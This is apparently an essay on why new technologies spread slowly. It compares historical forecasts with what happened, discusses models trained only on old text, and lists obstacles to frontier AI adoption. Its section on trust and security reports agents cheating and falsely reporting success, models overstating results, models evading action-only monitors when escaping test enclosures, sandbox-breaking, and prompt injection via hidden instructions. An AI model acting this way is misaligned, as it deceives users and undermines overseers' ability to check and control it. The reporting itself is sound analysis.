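People usually named the cost of equipment and the difficulty of making it fit with other equipment. Emery and Duncan did so for electric motors and Kay and Pemberton for containers, while Fagnant and Kockelman calculated how the cost would affect buyers of driverless cars. Biotechnology fits this pattern least well, because the expense that mattered most was testing drugs in patients, which OTA probably underestimated.

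However, these warnings were a poor guide to delay. Those about the price of driverless equipment, the mismatched containers of 1967 and the "tower of Babel" that some expected from independent software were all false alarms. In each case somebody could deal with the problem and stood to gain from it. Waymo sold rides instead of cars, shipping lines agreed on a standard box, and software firms found customers.

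The compatibility problems that lasted involved equipment that people had already bought and that still worked, such as belt-driven lathes, punch-card systems and chemical plants built around petroleum. A committee vote could not resolve these problems. The essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* calls the resilience of old technologies one of the most common surprises. Its example is the railway, which both supporters and opponents expected to replace horses. The number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905, because passengers and goods needed horses to get to the station. The engineers of 1904 similarly overlooked steam-driven factories that still worked.

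### Changes in how people work

The cases of electricity and containers support the claim that only a few people saw the need to reorganise work, and that those few gave it too little weight. None of the engineers Devine quotes asked whether managers and workers were ready for a different kind of factory. In Britain a magazine columnist doubted that manufacturers would rearrange their premises for containers, but Finnis's figures implied a payback period that left them no time to do so.

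Computing is an exception to the pattern. Diebold wrote about redesigning work in 1952, and in 1968 McKinsey made it the main explanation for disappointing results. Others gave it too little weight, including people on the national commission that worried about productivity rising too fast.

Modified crops and driverless cars are a different kind of exception. The farmer or passenger had almost nothing to reorganise, yet only the crops spread quickly. A forecaster who had learned from electricity to expect problems in the customer's workplace would have been right about computers, but the problems with driverless cars were elsewhere.

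Seven of the 13 misses involved people or organisations that the writers had left out: local regulators, factory managers, dockworkers, firms that were slow to copy the leaders, impatient investors, fire crews, and a state agency that stopped trusting a company. Three came from outside the technology: expensive fuel, the general fall in productivity growth, and the 2008 financial crisis. The other three concerned old factories that still worked, statistics that did not capture improvements in services, and the decades of research that each biotechnology technique needed. Other scorers might sort a few of these differently, but the first group would probably still be the largest.

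### Good and bad dates

Most people gave no date, and most of the dates given were too early. The main exceptions were New York's 1967 forecast for containers, OTA's for bulk chemicals, Collins's for the first treatments from the genome, and the ten-year projection of productivity by Jorgenson and colleagues.

Some of these forecasts were easier than they look. OTA's "at least 20 years", for example, could fail only if the change came sooner. But the successful forecasters all started from something that was already under way or that changes slowly, such as ships on order, the working life of a chemical plant or the time it takes to develop a drug. Dunn, who said "soon" in 1904, and Brin, who said five years in 2012, seem instead to have started from how good the technology was.

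The errors ran in both directions. New York was far too cautious about containers in 1963, and the experts who expected driverless cars to stay on campuses for decades were also too cautious. Forecast dates that were too early may be more common here than in general, because each case was chosen for its delay.

### Predictions from 1890 to 1940

Several researchers have scored old forecasts without selecting for delayed technologies. None scored lists of obstacles, so their results can't confirm the precision and recall above. But the results can show whether doubt and expertise improve forecasts in a wider sample, and whether predicted dates are usually too early.

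Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. This finding is a useful correction to the five cases, in which a writer who doubted everything would have scored quite well.

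Surprisingly, accuracy was at best weakly related to forecasters' general technical knowledge and unrelated to their knowledge of the particular subject. Forecasters were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than the technical changes themselves, as the electrical case would suggest.

In a 1983 study, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool looked in more depth at one technology, the telephone, and examined who had foreseen its social effects and how. The best forecasters had combined technical knowledge with an analysis of what customers would pay for, which may explain why technical knowledge alone helped so little in Wise's sample. But some of them ran telephone companies, so they could also help make their own forecasts come true.

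### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable success to 5 for a forecast that made them wonder what the writers had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

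About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included satellite broadcasts to people's homes and the widespread use of computers in business, while human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives were among the worst. About 80 per cent were right in computing and communication, compared with no more than half in the other eight fields, which included transport, health and materials.

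Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which doesn't make clear how likely they thought each innovation was. Muehlhauser infers this from their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called these even bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. They must therefore have thought each innovation on the main list was more than 83 per cent likely. By their estimates, at least 83 of the 100 should have happened, but only about 45 did.

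It is hard to say whether 45 per cent is a good score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list. Many of the forecasts were also vague enough for the eight judges to disagree about them.

Kahn and Wiener's forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" was one of the four best rated, and by 2000 it was plainly correct. But the intervening years included the productivity paradox. Because the forecast was about adoption, a scorer could rate it fully correct without noticing that there had been a slowdown.

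### Which forecasts get the timing right

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only two, its method and its time horizon, made a significant difference. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, as were those that used quantitative methods. Methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts that came true. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

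They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. If that holds generally, adding ten years to every promoter's date would make many forecasts worse. The early dates in the five cases would then partly reflect how the cases were chosen.

Even when as many forecasts are too pessimistic as too optimistic, the errors may differ in size. Someone who expects an event in ten years can be at most ten years too pessimistic, because the event can't happen before the forecast is made, but can be too optimistic by thirty years or more. An event that still hasn't happened has no date to compare with the forecast, so the comparison may leave out the forecasts that were most over-optimistic.

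### Technology Review's breakthroughs

MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose ten emerging technologies in 2001 and in each year from 2003 on, and predicted that they would soon have a profound effect on the economy and daily life. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the worldwide sales of the first 40, mostly for 2015.

| Sales | Number of technologies | Examples |
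|---|---|---|
| More than $10 billion | 4 | Data mining, biometrics |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 8 | Natural language processing, synthetic biology |
| Less than $1 billion | 21 | Personal genomics, quantum wires |
| Too vague to measure | 7 | Mechatronics, universal translation |

Funk then listed eight technologies that had passed $10 billion but that the magazine had never picked. The largest were smartphones, at $400 billion, and cloud computing, at $175 billion. If passing $10 billion counts as success, 4 of the magazine's 33 picks succeeded, a precision of 12 per cent. It had picked 4 of the 12 known successes, so its recall was at most 33 per cent, since Funk did not try to find everything it had missed.

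He blames the magazine's sources. The editors consulted university researchers, and many of the picks sound more like research fields than products. The technologies that grew large, including the four successful picks, mostly depended on chips, memory and internet connections that were rapidly getting better and cheaper. Albright had asked whether the same steady improvement explained Kahn and Wiener's success with computers. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but found nothing in their data to explain why.

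Funk's scoring is harsh in some ways and lenient in others. He compares the magazine's 10 per cent unfavourably with the 40-odd per cent for Kahn and Wiener, but their forecasts only had to materialise within 33 years, while the technologies the magazine picked had to reach $10 billion within 10 to 15. He also drew up the list of missed technologies after they had succeeded, which is much easier than picking them in advance, as the editors had to. On the other hand, he gave the magazine credit for "big data" when it had written "data mining".

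Funk argues that a forecast is of little use if it takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true. That may be so for an investor, but that cutoff is a poor test of whether the forecaster was wrong about the technology or only about the date. The magazine picked natural language processing in 2001. Its market was a few billion dollars in 2015, but the field has since produced ChatGPT, and anyone repeating the exercise today would have to rank it higher. Monoclonal antibodies would have looked just as weak 15 years after scientists learned to make them.

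### Predicting delay from earlier technologies

A forecaster could skip the list of obstacles and ask how long earlier technologies took to be adopted. The best-known figures come from Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

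By adoption they mean the year when a technology effectively arrives in a country, which records often don't show. They infer it from the shape of the curve. In a simplified form that leaves out the effect of national income,

log of use = level + trend × t + b × ln(t – year of invention – lag)

where t is the current year. The last term rises steeply soon after the technology arrives and flattens out later. Ten years after arrival the logarithm grows by about 0.1 a year, and fifty years after arrival by only 0.02. If use in one country is levelling off faster than in another, the technology probably arrived there more recently. From the growth of merchant fleets, for example, Comin and Hobijn estimated that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. The method does not always work. Foresight Institute notes that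 it gave acceptable results for about two-thirds of the combinations of country and technology.

The lags vary widely around the average. Foresight Institute gives a mean of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. One standard deviation either side of the mean is 8 to 86 years, which is not much better than RAND's "five to 20" for driverless cars. A later study of the same kind, which *technologies and their diffusion* (2018) quotes, found tenfold differences between short and long lags.

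Adoption lags have also become shorter. In the earlier version of Comin and Hobijn's work, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' levels of use have converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

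*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, provides the newest figures, covering 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. Part of this fall may come from measuring too soon. No country can yet have a recorded lag of 50 years for a technology invented in 2005, and a technology that has hardly spread is unlikely to be in the data. Even so, 15 years would be short by historical standards.

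Rua's container figures allow a rough test of the method. Freight railways had taken 79 years to reach half of the countries in her sample, cars 44 and trucks 35. A forecaster in 1956 who used the average, about 53 years, would have expected containers to reach half of the countries by 2009. Using only the shortest of the three would have given 1991. Containers got there in about 1976, so even the better forecast was about 15 years too late. Allowing for the fall in lags would have helped, but nobody had measured it in 1956.

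A more basic problem is that a technology's arrival date doesn't show how late the payoff will come, and late payoff was the main problem with electric motors and computers. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which studies 25 technologies, separates the lag in the formula from the level, which reflects how intensively a country uses a technology after adopting it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones on the lag but falling further behind on the level. Fink and colleagues find much the same for older technologies, with some signs of catching up since 2000. On average, developing economies still use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones.

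Using the average lag commits a forecaster to a number, which few of the people in the five cases offered, but it gives the same number for every use. With Kay and Pemberton's list of obstacles, a forecaster could also predict that small exporters will wait longer than large ones, and with OTA's, that bulk chemicals will take longer than medicines. Fye and colleagues found numerical methods better for predicting when something will happen and experts better for predicting what will happen. It therefore seems sensible to base the initial estimate of the date on past lags, then use the obstacles to judge which uses will come sooner or later.

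### Language models that have read only old text

In all of these comparisons, the person choosing the evidence knows how things turned out. A language model trained only on text from before 1905 might avoid this weakness, because that text would cover what an exceptionally well-read engineer could have known at the time, with no record of what happened in the 1920s.

Ordinary models can't play this part because they were trained on text about what happened later, a problem researchers call lookahead bias. In one test, a model had to predict the risks companies would face in 2020 from what their executives had told investors in 2019. It mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8 per cent of its answers, although the name did not yet exist. Telling a model to ignore what came later doesn't solve the problem. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites work in which models recalled economic figures even when told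 not to use information from after a set date, much as Fischhoff's students could not set aside an ending they had read. The paper's own experiment is more reassuring. A model that read central-bank documents to help estimate current economic conditions had some memory of later events, but this did not noticeably improve its forecasts.

The safer approach is to train a model from the beginning on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on English text from before 1931. To see how well it anticipated later events, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured its "surprise":

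surprise = –log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

If a 100-byte description scores 1.2 bits per byte instead of 1.0, the 20-bit difference means the model assigns it a probability about a million times lower. Talkie's surprise scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This is the closest thing so far to a measurement of foresight, but it still falls well short of one. The model may assign a low probability to a sentence about television because the event was unforeseeable, or only because the words were new. A fairer test would compare the probabilities it assigns to paired statements in the same style, such as that most factories would or would not have a motor on every machine by 1950. Even a model trained on a large body of text can forecast badly. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM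 that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers cast doubt on a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

Later text can still leak into the training data, because libraries add notes to old books, editors write new introductions, and catalogues contain wrong dates. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws, and the current one can still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Claude, a modern model, also graded talkie's answers during one stage of training, and Levine and colleagues admit that this inevitably shaped talkie's behaviour.

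Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions. When they taught their model, TypewriterLM, to follow instructions, they accepted only example answers whose vocabulary came from a pre-1913 source, apart from a few common words such as "the". They then asked several models about 1,744 historical events. The table shows the share of events for which each model gave correct information that was not in the question.

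| Model | Training text ends | Events before that date | Events after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The figures in the last column are very small, but they may understate the leaks, because the models also fail to answer questions about most of the events they should cover. TypewriterLM could answer questions about only a fifth of the earlier events. If it misses leaked events at the same rate, the true leak would be about five times as large, or 3 per cent. Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series of publications that started before 1913 and continued for decades. The library had recorded only the year each series began. Engineering journals are this kind of publication, so a test on factory electrification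 would be especially prone to such leaks.

Luo and colleagues mention forecasting the past as a possible future use, and a group in Zurich lists election forecasting among its plans in *History LLMs*. The published results for models limited to old text measure surprise and recall, and don't show whether such a model can name the obstacles to a technology.

When someone does run that test, a failure will be hard to interpret. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that six modern models, all far more capable than talkie, were unreliable at predicting scientific advances that came after their training. Giving them more of the earlier literature helped, but not enough to make them reliable. If a model trained on text up to 1905 fails to foresee the long life of steam-driven factories, the failure may reflect the model's limits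 more than the limits of what people could have foreseen in 1905.

A success would be more informative, provided it did not come from a leak, because old documents may contain signals that no single reader could notice. In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the language of patents. They found that people had often begun to describe two technologies in similar terms before inventors first combined them, sometimes decades before. The shift was spread over thousands of patents by different inventors. Their result concerns invention rather than diffusion, but trade journals might contain a similar scattered signal.

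Two of the five cases could already be tested with language models, because researchers in finance have trained families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows that larger models of this kind come much closer to ordinary ones in performance. Someone could ask a model with a 2001 cutoff what might end the productivity boom, or one with a 2016 cutoff what would delay driverless cars, and score the answers against the tables for those cases. The cases with cutoffs of 1967, 1970 and 1991 are harder to test because the historical models that Luo and colleagues survey stop by 1963 and the financial ones start in 2000. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as their cutoff because American works up to then are out of copyright, but most writing about containers and business computers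 is still in copyright.

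## What an obstacle inventory for frontier AI would contain

The warnings in the five cases are hard to score because most gave no date and few identified the users who would have to wait. An inventory of obstacles to frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) can avoid these faults by recording the same details for each obstacle.

### The fields of an entry

An entry in an obstacle inventory needs five fields:

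- the obstacle
- the mechanism by which it causes delay
- the sectors it affects
- the expected size and duration of the delay
- what would remove it

The entry "AI makes mistakes" would fill only the first field. A complete entry might say that hospitals will be slow to let AI report on X-rays because a radiologist must still read every image. It might add that this requirement will halve the saving for about five years, until regulators accept reports that no radiologist has read.

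The inventory needs a separate field for sectors because an obstacle can stop one group of users without affecting another. Containers reached most countries' ports long before small exporters had much use for them. The last field helps distinguish obstacles that somebody will profit from removing, such as mismatched containers, from those that persist, such as old factories that still work.

### How many businesses use AI

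Estimates of how many businesses use AI run from a quarter to nearly nine-tenths, because the surveys ask different people about different things.

The main official source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks American firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The Bureau then widened its question from "producing goods or services" to any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) gives a range of 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and early May 2026. The share had reached 24.6 per cent by early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page from the consultant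 Kent Applied that follows the survey.

These figures count every employer equally, whether it is a corner shop or a hospital. If a town has nine shops with five employees each and a hospital with 155, and only the hospital uses AI, 10 per cent of employers use it, but the hospital employs 78 per cent of the workers. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. The Bureau received replies from 117,000 firms, only about a tenth of those it contacted.

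Other surveys measure AI adoption differently. The payments company Ramp records which of its customers paid for an AI product each month, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cautions that this leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), drew 1,719 respondents. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenues above $1 billion. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers employees.

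| Respondents | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, early October 2026 | Any use in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp's US customers, September 2026 | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Executives in four countries, published in early 2026 | Active use by the firm | 69% |
| McKinsey's respondents, May and June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |
| Those in the row above whose organisations use AI | Scaling AI across the organisation | 44% |
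| US employees, August 2026 | Use at work a few times a year or more | 53% |
| The same employees | Use a few times a week or more | 32% |
| The same employees | Daily use | 16% |

"Scaling" is the nearest of these to use in production, and it still doesn't show that an important process depends on AI.

The Census figures will soon be harder to compare over time. Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence" since 19 October 2026, with a note that this was formerly known as AI. Willison (2026) wonders in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* whether the new wording will affect the answers. Anyone who uses the survey to track an obstacle will have to allow for two breaks in the series within a year.

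Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. According to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed, firms expected in the third quarter of 2023 that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. Bonney and colleagues reported in spring 2026 that firms expected a share of about 22 per cent by the autumn. That forecast was slightly too low.

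### What AI has done for productivity

In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 80 per cent of employees said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, nine in ten saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

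National figures show no surge either. US nonfarm business output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*).

A simple explanation is that people spend little time using AI. The executives averaged 1.5 hours a week. Suppose an hour with AI produces a quarter more than an hour without it. In a 40-hour week the gain is 1.5 × 0.25 ÷ 40, or just under 1 per cent. Spread over three years, that would be very hard to see in national statistics. Oliner and Sichel gave a similar explanation for computers in 1994, when there were too few computers to have much effect.

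Firms might instead be in the early part of the productivity J-curve, where they spend staff time redesigning work with nothing yet to show for it. This can't explain much so far, because few firms have started the redesign. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that most businesses using AI in the state had made no operational changes to support it.

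The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Managers have already overestimated AI's effects once. In 2025, 32 per cent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14 per cent reported in 2026 that it had.

### Whether institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's effects will be gradual even if the models keep improving rapidly. They divide the path from research to benefit into four stages: researchers develop methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the first three with language models, code editors that use AI, and people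 making simple apps. A better model speeds up the first stage directly, but hospitals still have to change their procedures and legislatures their laws.

They add that earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that AI can do, so regulation or other outside constraints often keep the remaining bottlenecks in place. In law and scientific research, faster work may just intensify competition. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

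*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people. The paper concedes that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. But it cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Because a language model resembles a human assistant, a doctor or lawyer can consult it without installing or redesigning anything.

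Narayanan and Kapoor cite a very different figure for doctors. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, about 12 per cent said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Most of the doctors used AI for something, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The two sides also disagree about how the spread of AI compares with that of personal computers. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive and that most people who tried AI used it little. By one estimate, generative AI accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours in August 2024.

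AI Futures Project suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users is how much they are willing to pay for it. By that measure, AI has spread extremely fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to Fortune (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026).

So far each side is right about a different group. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, compared with about 18 per cent of firms. People adopted AI quickly because they already had a phone or computer to run it on, much as American farmers could plant genetically modified soybeans with the machinery they already had. The farmers gained from the first harvest, but most firms are still waiting for a return on AI.

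The disagreement matters for the inventory because AI Futures Project expects the largest effects to come through the use of AI by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Few of the obstacles below would delay an AI company that uses its own models for research. If that research greatly improves the models, some of the obstacles could disappear much sooner than today's evidence suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen, but concede they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

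### Trusting and checking the work

The first obstacle is that AI does not complete tasks reliably and sometimes reports that it has finished when it has not. Companies increasingly give work to agents, AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves. If an agent cheats and then reports success, the company does not know which results to redo.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. If those rates held in ordinary work and each task were independent, a firm that gave Astra twenty tasks would have a 15 per cent chance of at least one dishonest result. With Fable, the chance would be 57 per cent. Gray Swan designed the scenarios as safety tests, so the rates in ordinary work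 are probably lower.

The problem is clearer on harder tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

This obstacle should shrink, since suppliers compete on reliability and the best models already rarely cheat. But the example of driverless cars, which still had trouble with roadworks in 2026, suggests it may not disappear.

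The second obstacle is the cost of checking and supervising AI's work. For a task that someone could do by hand,

time with AI = time to instruct it + time to check the result + share rejected × time to do the task by hand

Suppose a report takes an hour to write without AI. With AI, the writer spends 5 minutes on instructions and 15 on checking. The writer also rejects one report in ten and rewrites it by hand, which adds an average of 6 minutes per report, for a total of 26. If checking takes 45 minutes because the writer must go back to every source, the average rises to 56 minutes and AI saves only 4. A faster model would not change either average, because both count only the writer's time.

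Unlike unreliability, this obstacle could grow as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models were more likely than older ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions.

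Checking AI's work is easy when a computer can do it, for example by running tests on a program. No such test exists for a legal strategy or a diagnosis, so if checking is the main obstacle, AI should produce gains in software years before it does in law or medicine. The closest precedent is again the driverless car, which companies introduced one city at a time because its safety was hard to prove.

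### Reorganising work and replacing old systems

The benefits of electric motors and business computers came late because owners had to reorganise work around them. The evidence suggests a similar pattern for AI. Gallup found that only 14 per cent of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Of the firms using AI that Bonney and colleagues studied, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 per cent used it only to assist with tasks.

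Tinkoff and colleagues identify 92 "high performers", respondents who attributed at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429. By these figures, about 425 respondents had redesigned their work, but only about 68 of them, or 16 per cent, were high performers. Among those who had not, the share was about 2 per cent. Redesign may therefore be close to necessary, but it is far from sufficient. Successful firms may also find redesign easier to pay for, and McKinsey has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells advice on the subject, as it did in 1968.

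If history is a guide, this will be one of the longest delays. A construction equipment maker that McKinsey praised in 1968 had spent 12 years on its planning system.

Old software and scattered data are also obstacles. An AI agent can't answer a customer's question if the records it needs are split across three unconnected systems, or if the firm has no right to use them for this purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. The punch-card systems of the 1960s and the belt-driven lathes of 1904 were obstacles of the same kind.

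AI may be able to help with the software. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (404 Media, October 2026) reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. A bank could in principle use the same method to recover a program whose programmers retired long ago. Games suit the method because a computer can compare the result with the original, as *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, October 2026) explains, and many old business programs would allow that too. A hospital would still need permission to share its patients' records, and AI can't grant that.

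### Regulators, lawsuits and attackers

Liability and regulation delay the adoption of AI where a wrong answer can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. Doctors who rely on a chatbot remain responsible for the patient. Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation among the safeguards against careless use.

The past cases suggest watching for sudden action by one regulator more than for a burden of many rules. Lawsuits and conflicting state laws barely delayed driverless cars, while California's regulator twice stopped a company with a single order. For frontier AI, the most comparable event is the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law, reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could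 bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The investigation has not kept any product off the market so far.

Security is an obstacle because an agent needs access to be useful. An agent that can read a company's email and make payments can also leak the email or pay the wrong person, perhaps because an attacker has hidden instructions in a message. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that about 22 per cent of firms with no plans to use AI gave privacy or security as a reason.

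Agents' behaviour is improving. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the barriers around a model. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside those barriers in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The tests did not measure how well the model resists attackers. Fears about hackers have so far been a false alarm for driverless cars, but a thief has much less to gain from hacking a car than from hacking an agent with access to accounts.

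### Computing, electricity and local voters

A shortage of computing power raises the price of AI before it stops anyone from using it. Fortune reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts.

Customers are beginning to limit their use of AI because of operating costs. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had done so. The price of each unit of text that a model processes has fallen, but agents use so many units that bills have risen. High performers ran into this limit with coding agents about three times as often as others. Cost hardly deters firms from starting, since only about 7 per cent of the North Carolina firms without plans for AI mentioned it. The shortage therefore holds back the heaviest users, who have also gained the most from AI.

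New data centres would relieve a shortage of computing power, but they take years to build. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* warned that late deliveries of generators or cooling units, or a shortage of skilled workers, could delay projects in their final stages. In 1891 Louis Bell named a similar obstacle, the lack of cheap electricity for large factories, which lasted until utility rates fell after 1914.

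Local opposition can prevent data centres from being built. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that the industry lost almost all of the votes. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

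The votes show that the hostility is widespread, but not that it will delay AI by much. A town that votes on a data centre probably has a reason to object to one, and the country has more than 3,000 counties. When dockers closed a container terminal at Tilbury, the ships went to Antwerp. A developer can likewise move to another county, though this usually takes extra time and more power lines. The delay would be much longer if whole states also rejected data centres, because developers would have fewer places to go.

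### School bans

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, September 2026).

An institution can ban AI in a day, but the evidence that might persuade it to lift the ban takes school years to collect. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Recent trials have had conflicting results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led tutoring with AI raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations.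 *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations.

Both results could be right, since the teachers in Sierra Leone led the sessions. A district could reasonably respond to these results by waiting or by letting teachers decide.

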